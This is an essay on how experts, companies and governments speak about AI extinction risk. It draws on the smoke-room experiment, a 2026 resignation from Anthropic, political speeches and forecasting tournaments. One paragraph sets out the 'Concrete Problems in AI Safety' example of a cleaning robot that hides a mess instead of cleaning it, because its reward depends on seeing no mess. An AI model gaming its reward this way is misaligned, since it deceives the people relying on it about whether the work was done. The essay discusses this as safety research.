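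A fellow scientist called Stefan replied in the comments that people who make dramatic predictions are exceptions, and that they risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility. Schmidt's examples are compatible with Stefan's reply, because a few people may make dramatic predictions while the committees that write the official reports lean towards caution. But committees that preferred calculable things would write much the same reports as committees that disliked drama, and the handful of cases that Brysse and colleagues had can't show which explanation is right. Either explanation is relevant to AI, where nobody can calculate the chance of extinction.

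### The smoke-filled room

Listeners also contribute to the loop when they take other people's calm as a sign of safety. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male Columbia University students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a small wall vent. They ended the trial if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, by which time it was thick enough to obscure the students' vision.

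| Who was in the room | Reports within six minutes |
| --- | --- |
| One student alone (24 students) | 75% of students |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke (10 students) | 10% of students |
| Three students (8 groups) | At least one report in 38% of groups |

If students in groups of three had reported the smoke as often as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups, since the chance of all three failing to do so is only 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Those who had done nothing said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire but steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley's explanation was that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

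Only ten students were in the condition with actors. There was also no fire, so the students who stayed in their seats were right, though only by luck. The experiment is good evidence that other people's calm makes us slower to act. To find out whether that calm makes us worse at judging danger overall, Latané and Darley would have needed real fires in some rooms and harmless smoke in others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In his view, the main use of a fire alarm is social. Most alarms are false, so the bell is fairly weak evidence of a fire, but once it rings, everybody knows that everybody has heard it, so people can leave without looking silly. Yudkowsky argued that signs of danger from AI would accumulate without any event that made worry respectable in this way, and that people who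 waited for one would wait too long.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, criticised this argument in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that groups can fail to act because their members are embarrassed to show fear, but doubted that fire alarms overcome this in the way Yudkowsky described. People often ignore an alarm until they see someone else leave. They also act against plenty of dangers that have no alarm, so the lack of one for AI is less worrying than it sounds. Grace thought that smaller events could gradually reduce the embarrassment.

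Grace's view is more hopeful because it gives individuals something to do. If one student in the waiting room had stood up and said "that looks like smoke," the other two would have seen that someone was worried.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood it well but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to win the race themselves.

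The rest of the thread is less gloomy than most of the coverage suggested. Coxon was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American AI companies more likely. He suggested that governments or companies might need costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving AI models, to prevent a global race. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

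The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by September 13. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post got about 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies. Colleagues had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time current employees agreed in public.

Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, according to the post timestamps. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and gave an estimate of more than 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected reactions from other current and former staff. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's worry was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not have a probability for literal extinction but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind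 in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

On September 13, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He had just published an essay on pacing AI development, which CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported as a call to slow down. The two still disagreed about what to do. As paddo points out, Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting model training, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

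Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden an opinion express it after seeing others do so. The speed of the replies fits this explanation, because people rarely form a view about extinction in an hour and a half. But the replies are a poor guide to how common the view is. Zeteo chose nine alarmed people from an industry that employs thousands. Colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating also had little reason to say so that week, and may have kept quiet as worried people do in ordinary weeks.

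The replies also did not prove Coxon's claim about executives. He named none and gave no example of someone who had said one thing in private and another in public. Amodei had given his figure of 25% to a reporter a year earlier, so he at least had not hidden it. Some mild statements may also accurately describe what the speaker thinks. Hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast" and was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A reader can't tell whether Clark was softening a stronger fear or reporting a real doubt.

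Hostile replies came almost as quickly. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and said he had been inhaling the industry's fumes. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spoke of a "psy op". Musk was responding to the researcher Parker Thayer, who suspected a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI, partly because accounts that warn about extinction had spread the thread within minutes. Other critics repeated the argument that such warnings are a sales pitch. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity, as people with a message normally do.

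Many critics focused on how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He had written that he spent "the last three years" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is accurate for the two combined, but nearly all of that time was at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Some critics said six weeks, and paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most.

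His description of Anthropic's culture deserves less weight than a veteran's, because someone who has been at a company for a few months has heard fewer private conversations. Hubinger and other longer-serving colleagues made up for much of this by confirming his description. His claims about the power of AI systems don't depend on his time at Anthropic.

The short stay also bears on Coxon's motives, because Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months and he gave his up by leaving two months early. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would do in future. That is much milder than the line most people read, "Neither company is acting responsibly".

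Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objects that Coxon had ties to the effective altruism movement before he trained a large model, so his worry did not come from what he saw at work. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence. If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence about what insiders can see. But his objection doesn't explain why colleagues with other histories agreed with Coxon.

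The most useful criticism came from Forlini (2026), who complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents, and nothing that the public or regulators could act on. She is right about the documents but less fair about the remedies, since a temporary ban is fairly specific. Still, readers could check Coxon's claim about private fear only against his colleagues' word.

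Even Coxon took some care to sound sensible, telling Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly". The Information still titled its article about him *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. A researcher who watched this would have learned that speaking plainly can bring ridicule and questions about one's past. But they would also have seen Coxon get television interviews and an audience of millions, so expressing alarm no longer brings only drawbacks.

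### Plain or measured warnings

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether to speak as plainly as Coxon did. The best-known example of a measured approach is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors included Amodei, then at Google, and Paul Christiano. They wrote about accidents in machine learning, using the running example of a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess. They mentioned more extreme scenarios, but argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking them, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

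"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) openly explained its framing, which was reasonable for a research paper. An engineer who thought extinction was science fiction could still work on its cleaning-robot problems, and many did work on such problems. Yet readers would hardly have guessed how worried some of its authors were or would become. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later gave high estimates of the risk. They may have become more worried after 2016, so the paper doesn't prove that they understated their fears. But it does show how a field can grow up with a language in which researchers seldom mention what they fear most.

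Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposite case in a 2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe about the danger. He argued that listeners will treat extinction as an embarrassing subject if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it, but will often treat it as an ordinary serious subject if the speaker does. He asked people to be less apologetic without feigning more fear than they felt. His evidence came largely from his own experience of such conversations, and nobody has tested his claim with an experiment like Latané and Darley's smoke study.

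Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes their claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, such as those behind the Titanic and Chernobyl. The examples are real, but Soares and Yudkowsky picked them knowing how they ended. A fair count would also include the thousands of crossings on which passengers were calm and the ship arrived safely, as well as alarms that came to nothing.

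The case for moderation starts from the harm a wrong forecast can do. NASA's failed forecast of 1992 made the agency more cautious and gave its critics an example to use against it. Coxon wrote of what could happen "by the end of the decade", and if 2030 passes quietly, people will quote him. That would be unfair to someone who puts the risk at 10%, since that estimate implies a 90% chance that nothing happens, but it would still make the next warning less credible.

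Fear may also be a poor way to persuade. Schmidt cites social scientists who found that frightening messages do little to get people involved in solving long-term problems. But he doubts that climate scientists hold back for this reason, because they would have to believe that playing down the danger motivates people more than the truth does, and to show hope they don't feel.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the dilemma honestly, and critics used his words against him. They often quote him as saying that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, he also says that scientists are bound to include every doubt, that the news media reward simple and dramatic statements, and that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest. He adds, "I hope that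 means being both."

Separating tone from content resolves some of the dispute. Readers of Geoffrey Irving's flatly stated 50% estimate won't think he believes 5%. Mildness reinforces the loop only when it changes or hides the estimate. An expert can speak mildly to keep an audience and still state an estimate, its basis and its uncertainty.

Softening the number itself harms people other than the speaker. Suppose half of the experts who publicly say 2% believe it and the other half privately believe 20%. A listener who knows this has to read every "2%" as 11% on average. Experts who sincerely think the risk is low can't get that across, because colleagues who privately disagree give the same number. Exaggeration does the same to people who are sincerely afraid. So people who believe the risk is small have as much reason as Soares to want worried people to speak plainly.

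### Sceptics who apologise

In some AI policy meetings, the pressure is instead to soften doubts about superhuman AI. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who has attended such meetings, wrote in Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that people who raise these doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. He thinks the apology gives them credibility by assuring the others that they still belong to the group. Anyone who asks others at a meeting to acknowledge that such AI is implausible risks seeming unhelpful or appearing to bring politics into a technical discussion.

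The same loop also works in the opposite direction. When doubters understate their doubts, the others hear little disagreement and grow more confident, so the next doubter has to apologise more. If a sceptic privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% but says 5% to stay in the conversation, the people in the room will overestimate how far experts agree with them.

Salvaggio's account is one person's, and he holds strong views. He wrote that many apparent improvements in AI were design tricks that made the systems seem more reliable, a claim that is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But someone can be wrong about AI and still describe a meeting accurately. His account also fits what Latané and Darley saw, because their students were following the people around them and would presumably have left the room if the others had.

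Listeners can't correct for this by raising every mild estimate, because what speakers hold back depends on their audience. An AI researcher may hide some worry on a panel of sceptical colleagues, or some doubt at a conference on superintelligence. It helps to ask which answer would have embarrassed the speaker in front of that audience, and to give more weight to experts who gave it anyway.

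## How governments have used the language of calm

Readers can compare a politician's claim of calm balance with what the government does next. Between 2023 and 2026, British and American officials used much the same reassuring language when they founded a safety institute, vetoed a safety law and dismissed the danger altogether.

### Sunak's disclaimer

On October 26, 2023, a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and promised listeners "peace of mind" three times. He also said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over that right now and that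 he didn't "want to be alarmist."

His argument would be the same without the remark about alarmism. He said that however unlikely these risks were, the consequences would be incredibly serious, and that leaders had to act when so many AI developers were warning about them. Huw Price makes the same point with his "big bang, low bar" rule. The advice about sleep also makes sense if he meant that the public could relax because the government was working on the problem.

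The government published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services, and Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". But he refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. He said the companies had "trusted" Britain with privileged access to their models, though without a law they could still withhold it.

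Commercial interests explain the lack of regulation quite well. Sunak said there would always be a presumption in favour of innovation, and that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The CBI (2023), a business lobby, welcomed his refusal to rush regulation and put the possible gain from AI adoption at £38 billion by 2030. Commercial interests explain the warnings less well, since a government that only wanted investment had little reason to quote a statement about extinction.

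People heard alarm despite the disclaimer. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for Sunak, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that he had emphasised speculative catastrophes over harms AI was already causing. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later had as its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, whose estimate of 50% would certainly worry most people.

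### Newsom's veto

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, addressed AI catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

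Both sides of the debate over California's SB 1047 claimed to be moderate. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "urgent and common sense". Governor Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulation required "a delicate balance". He disagreed both with the bill and with people who saw no problem to solve, which put him in the middle.

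Newsom acknowledged the risk and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he feared this would give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Its strict standards also did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so they would apply to a large model even when it did something basic.

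His complaint about small models is a reason to cover more systems, while his complaint about basic tasks is a reason to cover fewer. A law based on how people use AI could address both, but the veto did not create one. It removed the bill's safeguards for the largest models and did nothing about the small ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also disputed how strict the standards were, since the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

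A law that regulates how AI is used would have difficulty covering the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models behind it and had not deployed them.

Newsom also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and praised work against "demonstrable risks". These standards fit his promise not to wait for a catastrophe only if tests of a model's abilities can demonstrate a risk. His call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities suggests that they can, but he didn't say what result would be enough.

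Industry pressure is an obvious alternative explanation. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation. But he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI, so he wasn't protecting the industry from all regulation. He drew the line between present harms and speculative dangers, which is also roughly where it would cost the biggest developers least.

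### Vance in Paris

The summit series that Sunak started had dropped "safety" from its name by the time it reached Paris in February 2025. Vice President Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of safety. He said the future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he allowed that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

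Vance never argued that the risk of catastrophe was small. "Hand-wringing" describes the people who worry, so the deletion test removes it. His remaining claims are about the harm regulation could do, and his alarm about that harm can make him sound relaxed about catastrophe. He said that too much regulation could "kill" a transformative industry, and that a wrong choice would alter "the very future of the project" that the American founders began.

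He also used the argument from motives, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. That question is equally sensible whether the incumbent wants rules or opposes them.

Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. Judging by his speech, he may have had several reasons besides his view of the risk. He complained at length about European rules that burden American technology companies, and expected the United States to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

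Bias and work stayed on the agenda in all three cases, but they did not mean the same thing each time.

| Official | Loss of control or catastrophe | Bias | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunak, 2023 | Unlikely, but serious enough to act on | One of the social harms the institute would study | New jobs, with no mention of lost ones |
| Newsom, 2024 | Real, but the wrong bill | Fairness as a guiding principle | Disruption of the workforce, as a current risk |
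| Vance, 2025 | Set aside in favour of opportunity | Political slant in AI systems | A promise that AI will never replace people |

AI ethics researchers usually use "bias" to describe systems that treat some groups worse than others. Vance's example of bias was an image generator that drew George Washington as a black man. His promise about jobs was a forecast, and he made it with more confidence than most economists would.

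### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". The title is a claim of balance, but *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He proposed mild remedies, asking companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

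David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company bends its industry's rules to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

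Sacks's quoted post is entirely about Anthropic's purpose and doesn't address whether AI is as unpredictable as Clark thinks. If Anthropic wanted to burden its smaller rivals, as Sacks charges, we would expect it to have supported rules that weigh most heavily on them. SB 1047, the best-known state AI safety bill, covered only the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom complained that it left out the small ones. That counts somewhat against Sacks's charge, although a startup that builds on a large company's model could still bear some of the cost indirectly.

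Anthropic responded by stressing how much it agreed with the government. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vance. Anthropic may have been sincere, but a company would respond the same way if it had learned that sounding afraid draws political attacks. Other companies could see what had happened.

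### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development brought the dispute to President Trump in September 2026. Trump's position varied more than the usual account, in which he moved from dismissal to openness. On September 13, Ingham's *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026) reported that Trump opposed a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. The next day he posted six messages calling the fears about AI a hoax. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he thought them "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

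Trump's tone was not calm. He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Like Vance in his speech, he was reassuring about AI but alarmed about people who wanted to restrain it. Trump also undercut his use of the word "hoax". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and recalls that his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

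Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust the companies, but people who ask for something that would ruin them are usually sincere. His argument also contradicted his allies Vance and Sacks, who had distrusted the companies because regulation would enrich them.

More formal steps followed:

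- On September 29 Trump said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names its heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. It was to consult public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds.
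- In early November, days after the midterm elections, he told the television programme 60 Minutes that the risks could be managed and that he didn't mind guardrails. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), reports that he offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, so long as the United States didn't become a distant second to China.
- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

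Trump spoke very differently about AI in November than he had in September, but his policy changed much less. He opposed a slowdown throughout and left most of the checking to the companies. The word "guardrails" helped to hide this because it can refer to almost anything. Newsom, for example, called for "proactive guardrails" in his message vetoing a bill that would have imposed some.

Nothing learned about AI between September 13 and 14 explains why talk of guardrails gave way to talk of a hoax overnight. There are other possible explanations. Share prices slipped on the Monday of the posts, as investors considered how slower development would affect demand for chips and data centres. The investor Michael Burry argued that Trump couldn't risk the economic crash that a slowdown would bring, according to 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026). In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) adds the race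 with China, the attention of technology executives and Trump's sense that the AI boom is his own achievement. Data centres had also become a major issue in the midterms, which may help explain the softer language in November.

All these pressures would have pushed Trump towards calm whether or not AI was dangerous, so his calm is very weak evidence about the danger. The argument about China has more substance, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But winning a race to build something uncontrollable doesn't help the winner, so the argument works only if the risk is already known to be fairly small, or if a rival would build the same thing anyway. When 60 Minutes asked whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, Trump avoided the trade-off by answering that the risks were manageable.

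### The Carnegie commentary, three years on

The most careful case against focusing policy on superintelligence came before most of these decisions. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) called superintelligence speculative but didn't claim it was impossible. He asked leaders to check whether talk of it was diverting resources from known problems, justifying policies with serious drawbacks, or excluding people from the discussion.

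The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 are a good example of diversion. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they placed few requirements on products already on sale. When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to Congress, he likewise proposed licences for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

His technical doubts have not held up well. He thought the gains from more data and computing power might soon run out, that investors might not sustain the rising costs, and that people still did the essential work in scientific discoveries credited to AI. By 2026 investors were still paying and AI was proving famous theorems. His point about people still has some force, since Levent Alpöge guided Claude, but it is much weaker.

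A later commentary, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), approved of policymakers' turn in Paris away from existential risk. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve alignment. It also called developing superintelligence before solving alignment extremely risky, so its case for calm depended almost entirely on its timeline. Fourteen months later, Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down.

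O'Shaughnessy's political argument has a mixed record. If talk of superintelligence crowds out present harms, officials who dismiss that talk should give more attention to those harms, but the Trump administration did not. On returning to office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, including its provisions on present harms, and his vice president then told the Paris summit to stop worrying about safety. Dislike of regulation probably explains both actions, but neglecting extinction risk did not help people harmed by biased systems.

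He was more accurate about who would get a say. He warned that fear of superintelligence would turn AI into a national security issue and move decisions into forums that exclude civil rights groups. Three years later, Trump put the head of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The promise to consult public interest groups may reduce this exclusion if officials listen to them.

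O'Shaughnessy also wrote that evidence might one day show superintelligence to be more than science fiction, and that his advice applied only until then. Few of the politicians said as clearly what would change their minds.

### Whether the public is calm

The reassurance hasn't persuaded most Americans. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

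The 73% figure needs careful reading because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", as could Sunak, who told people not to lose sleep. The poll also dates from the month of Coxon's resignation, when the subject was widely discussed. People who think AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their jobs or of a data centre being built nearby.

Most respondents can't have studied the case for catastrophe, so their worry is no better as evidence about AI than a president's confidence. But it matters politically, because a leader who calls the danger a hoax is contradicting many of his own voters and has more reason than Sunak did to use milder language.

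## Whether calm speakers have been right more often than alarmed ones

A record of correct predictions would be better evidence about AI than a president's confidence or the public's worry. A reader with no time to study the arguments has a reason to trust calm people if they have usually been right.

Each side says it has the better record. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts experts who say reasonable things and keep being wrong with experts who say "completely insane things" and keep being right. The first group includes the commentator Ed Zitron, who kept predicting that AI wouldn't get any better. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, gives the opposite impression. It begins with the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which didn't happen until 1997.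 Neither source can show which side has done better, because Bregman picked sceptics who had failed, and the Archive sorts predictions into falsified and still open, with no category for any that came true.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses dated predictions whose outcomes both sides could later agree on. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a good example, the prediction that by the end of the year AI would not play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. By June, Anthropic's model Fable had finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours, and in August the author judged that the prediction had already failed.

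Many reassurances are too vague or too long-range to judge right or wrong so far. The 2009 AAAI panel gave no dates, for instance, and nobody can check most of the answers in Etzioni's 2016 survey before 2041.

Comparing the two groups also requires collecting statements from both sides regardless of how they turned out. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, one of which had come true. Loud predictions tend to be bold, and bold predictions usually fail, so a 20% success rate among them shows little about the quieter forecasts the same people made.

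Predictions about what AI can do need to be scored separately from predictions about harm. One of the misses in the Ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The remark counts against Hinton's judgement of how fast AI improves and spreads, but it wasn't a warning of catastrophe, which he began giving only years later.

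### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The nearest thing to a fair test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, and the organisers fixed the wording before anyone knew the outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

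The superforecasters were calmer about AI than the experts. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, compared with the experts' 9%. AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The superforecasters' score on this question is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

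One question is weak evidence, however. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, a 2.3% event will happen about once in 43 tries. Over 38 independent questions, each with a 2.3% chance, the chance of at least one such event is 59%. Comparing the groups is a little more informative, because the experts had given the gold medal 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. A reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, which is far from conclusive.

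Three other questions were about AI's scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved, and the Brier score if we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
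| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did worse than someone who said 50% every time, and the calmer group was the worse of the two. The four misses aren't independent, though. Rapid progress in language models caused all of them, so anyone who misjudged that progress was likely to get all four wrong.

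Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, where the superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate about green technology but less accurate about AI. Their calm about AI may therefore have come more from a general tendency to expect less change than from a judgement about AI itself.

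Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

The tournament was also meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well agree about long-term risks. They didn't, since every correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of those risks was close to zero. So the superforecasters' failure to predict AI benchmark results doesn't refute their low estimates of extinction risk, and their success in other tournaments does little to support those estimates. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that tournament questions have to be narrow and clear-cut, while most real problems are not.

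### Other forecasts of AI's abilities

An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, and superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but those of the superforecasters were still too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, so a person didn't have to be a specialist to do well.

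Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, extends the comparison to October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off over the previous 18 months, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

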